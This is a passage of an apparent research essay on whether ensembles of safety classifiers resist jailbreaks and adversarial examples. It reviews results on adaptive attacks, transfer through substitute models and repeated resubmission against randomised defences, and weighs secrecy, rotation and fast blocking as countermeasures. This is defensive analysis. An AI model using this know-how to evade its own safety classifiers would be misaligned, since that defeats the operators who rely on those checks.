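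Researchers next tried to make ensemble members differ. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (2019) rewarded members during training for disagreeing about which wrong answers were most plausible. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training* (2019) trained members so that a change that strongly affected one would affect the others less. *ATHENA* (2020) instead trained each member on pictures altered in a different way, and argued that weak defences complement each other as their number and variety grow.

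Later tests of several such defences were discouraging. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) retested three ensembles with attacks fitted to each one:

| How the members differed | Accuracy under attack, original test | Accuracy under attack, retest |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for disagreeing about wrong answers | 48% | 0% |
| Each learned a different way of dividing the labels into two groups | 57% | under 5% |
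| Different numerical precision | 13.5%, with larger changes allowed | 1.5% |

The ensemble trained to disagree had looked strong largely because the original attacks stopped too early. But none of the three used a veto, and the retest did not show whether requiring all members to agree would have made such a defence stronger.

In *DVERGE*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) acknowledged that earlier methods had left ensembles easy to fool. They trained each member on pictures designed to exploit the others' weaknesses, which nearly eliminated transfer within the ensemble. Adding members then made the ensemble more robust against attacks developed on other models. But the method was not meant to stop an attacker with full access. For that, they recommend also training the members on attacks against themselves. A low $q$ doesn't mean that an attack on all the members together will fail.

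Joint attacks may be harder on text than on pictures. An attacker can adjust a pixel in tiny steps and measure the effect on every classifier, but the smallest possible change to a prompt is a character or a word. However, changes to a picture have to stay small in these tests, while a jailbreaker can rewrite the whole prompt. *The Attacker Moves Second* found that adaptive attacks defeated 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, most of them more than 90% of the time. Those tests covered each defence alone, so they don't show how well several would work together.

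### Does a higher cost last?

Defenders of mixed stacks can reply that different members still make an attack take more work, even if they can't stop it. Paid attackers found Anthropic's probe and classifier hard to beat, though perhaps not because their designs differ. Alotaibi and Ahmed's six-member stack was not detectably stronger than its best member.

*The Attacker Moves Second* argues that a defence isn't secure if a cluster of GPUs can defeat it in a day. That is a sensible standard for security, but a defence that fails it can still be worth having, because many attackers have no such cluster and an operator can ban accounts that make thousands of suspicious attempts.

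More seriously, the attacker pays for the search once and can then reuse the result. If finding a jailbreak costs $10,000 and it works 10,000 times before the operator blocks it, each use costs $1. Making the search ten times as expensive raises that to $10, but so does blocking the jailbreak after 1,000 uses. Fast detection and repair can therefore help as much as a better classifier stack. Variety between deployments also helps, because the jailbreak then works in fewer places.

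To keep jailbreaks harder over time, the operator would have to hide which classifier blocked a prompt, its score, and any difference in response time. The operator would also have to keep the choice of classifiers secret, because an attacker could download a public guard model and practise on it without limit or risk of a ban. Honest users whose requests are blocked would then get less explanation.

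Secrecy also has limits. *Evaluating Ensemble Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) warns that hiding a model's details is bound to fail as a defence, because an attacker can train a substitute and attack that instead. Results from Bui and colleagues support this. Images designed to fool a set of three architectures fooled all three 41% of the time. When tested on other sets of three that shared only one architecture with the original, the same images fooled every member 24% to 25% of the time. An attacker who guessed two of the three architectures wrong would therefore succeed more than half as often as one who guessed all three correctly.

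Varying the stack could also help, but picking one member at random for each request would be a mistake. If a prompt beats one member out of five, an attacker who keeps sending it will get through after five attempts on average. If all five checked every request and any one of them could block it, that prompt would never get through. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* describes a similar flaw in an image classifier that used random numbers. The classifier mislabelled even unaltered pictures 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could resubmit the same picture until it was mislabelled.

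It makes more sense to run every member on every request and replace members as attacks change. Rice growers in Niigata, Japan, do something comparable to control blast, a fungal disease. *Long-term blast control in high eating quality rice using multilines* (Ishikawa, Kuroda and colleagues, 2022) describes a mixture of nearly identical rice lines with different resistance to blast, which covered 94,000 hectares in 2005. Monitoring shows which races of the fungus can overcome the current lines, and the proportions of the lines in the seed mixture change in response.

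Replacing a classifier with a retrained copy may not be enough, since most of the strongest jailbreaks in the 150-model study also worked on retrained models. A replacement trained on examples of the attacks that beat the old classifier would probably work better.
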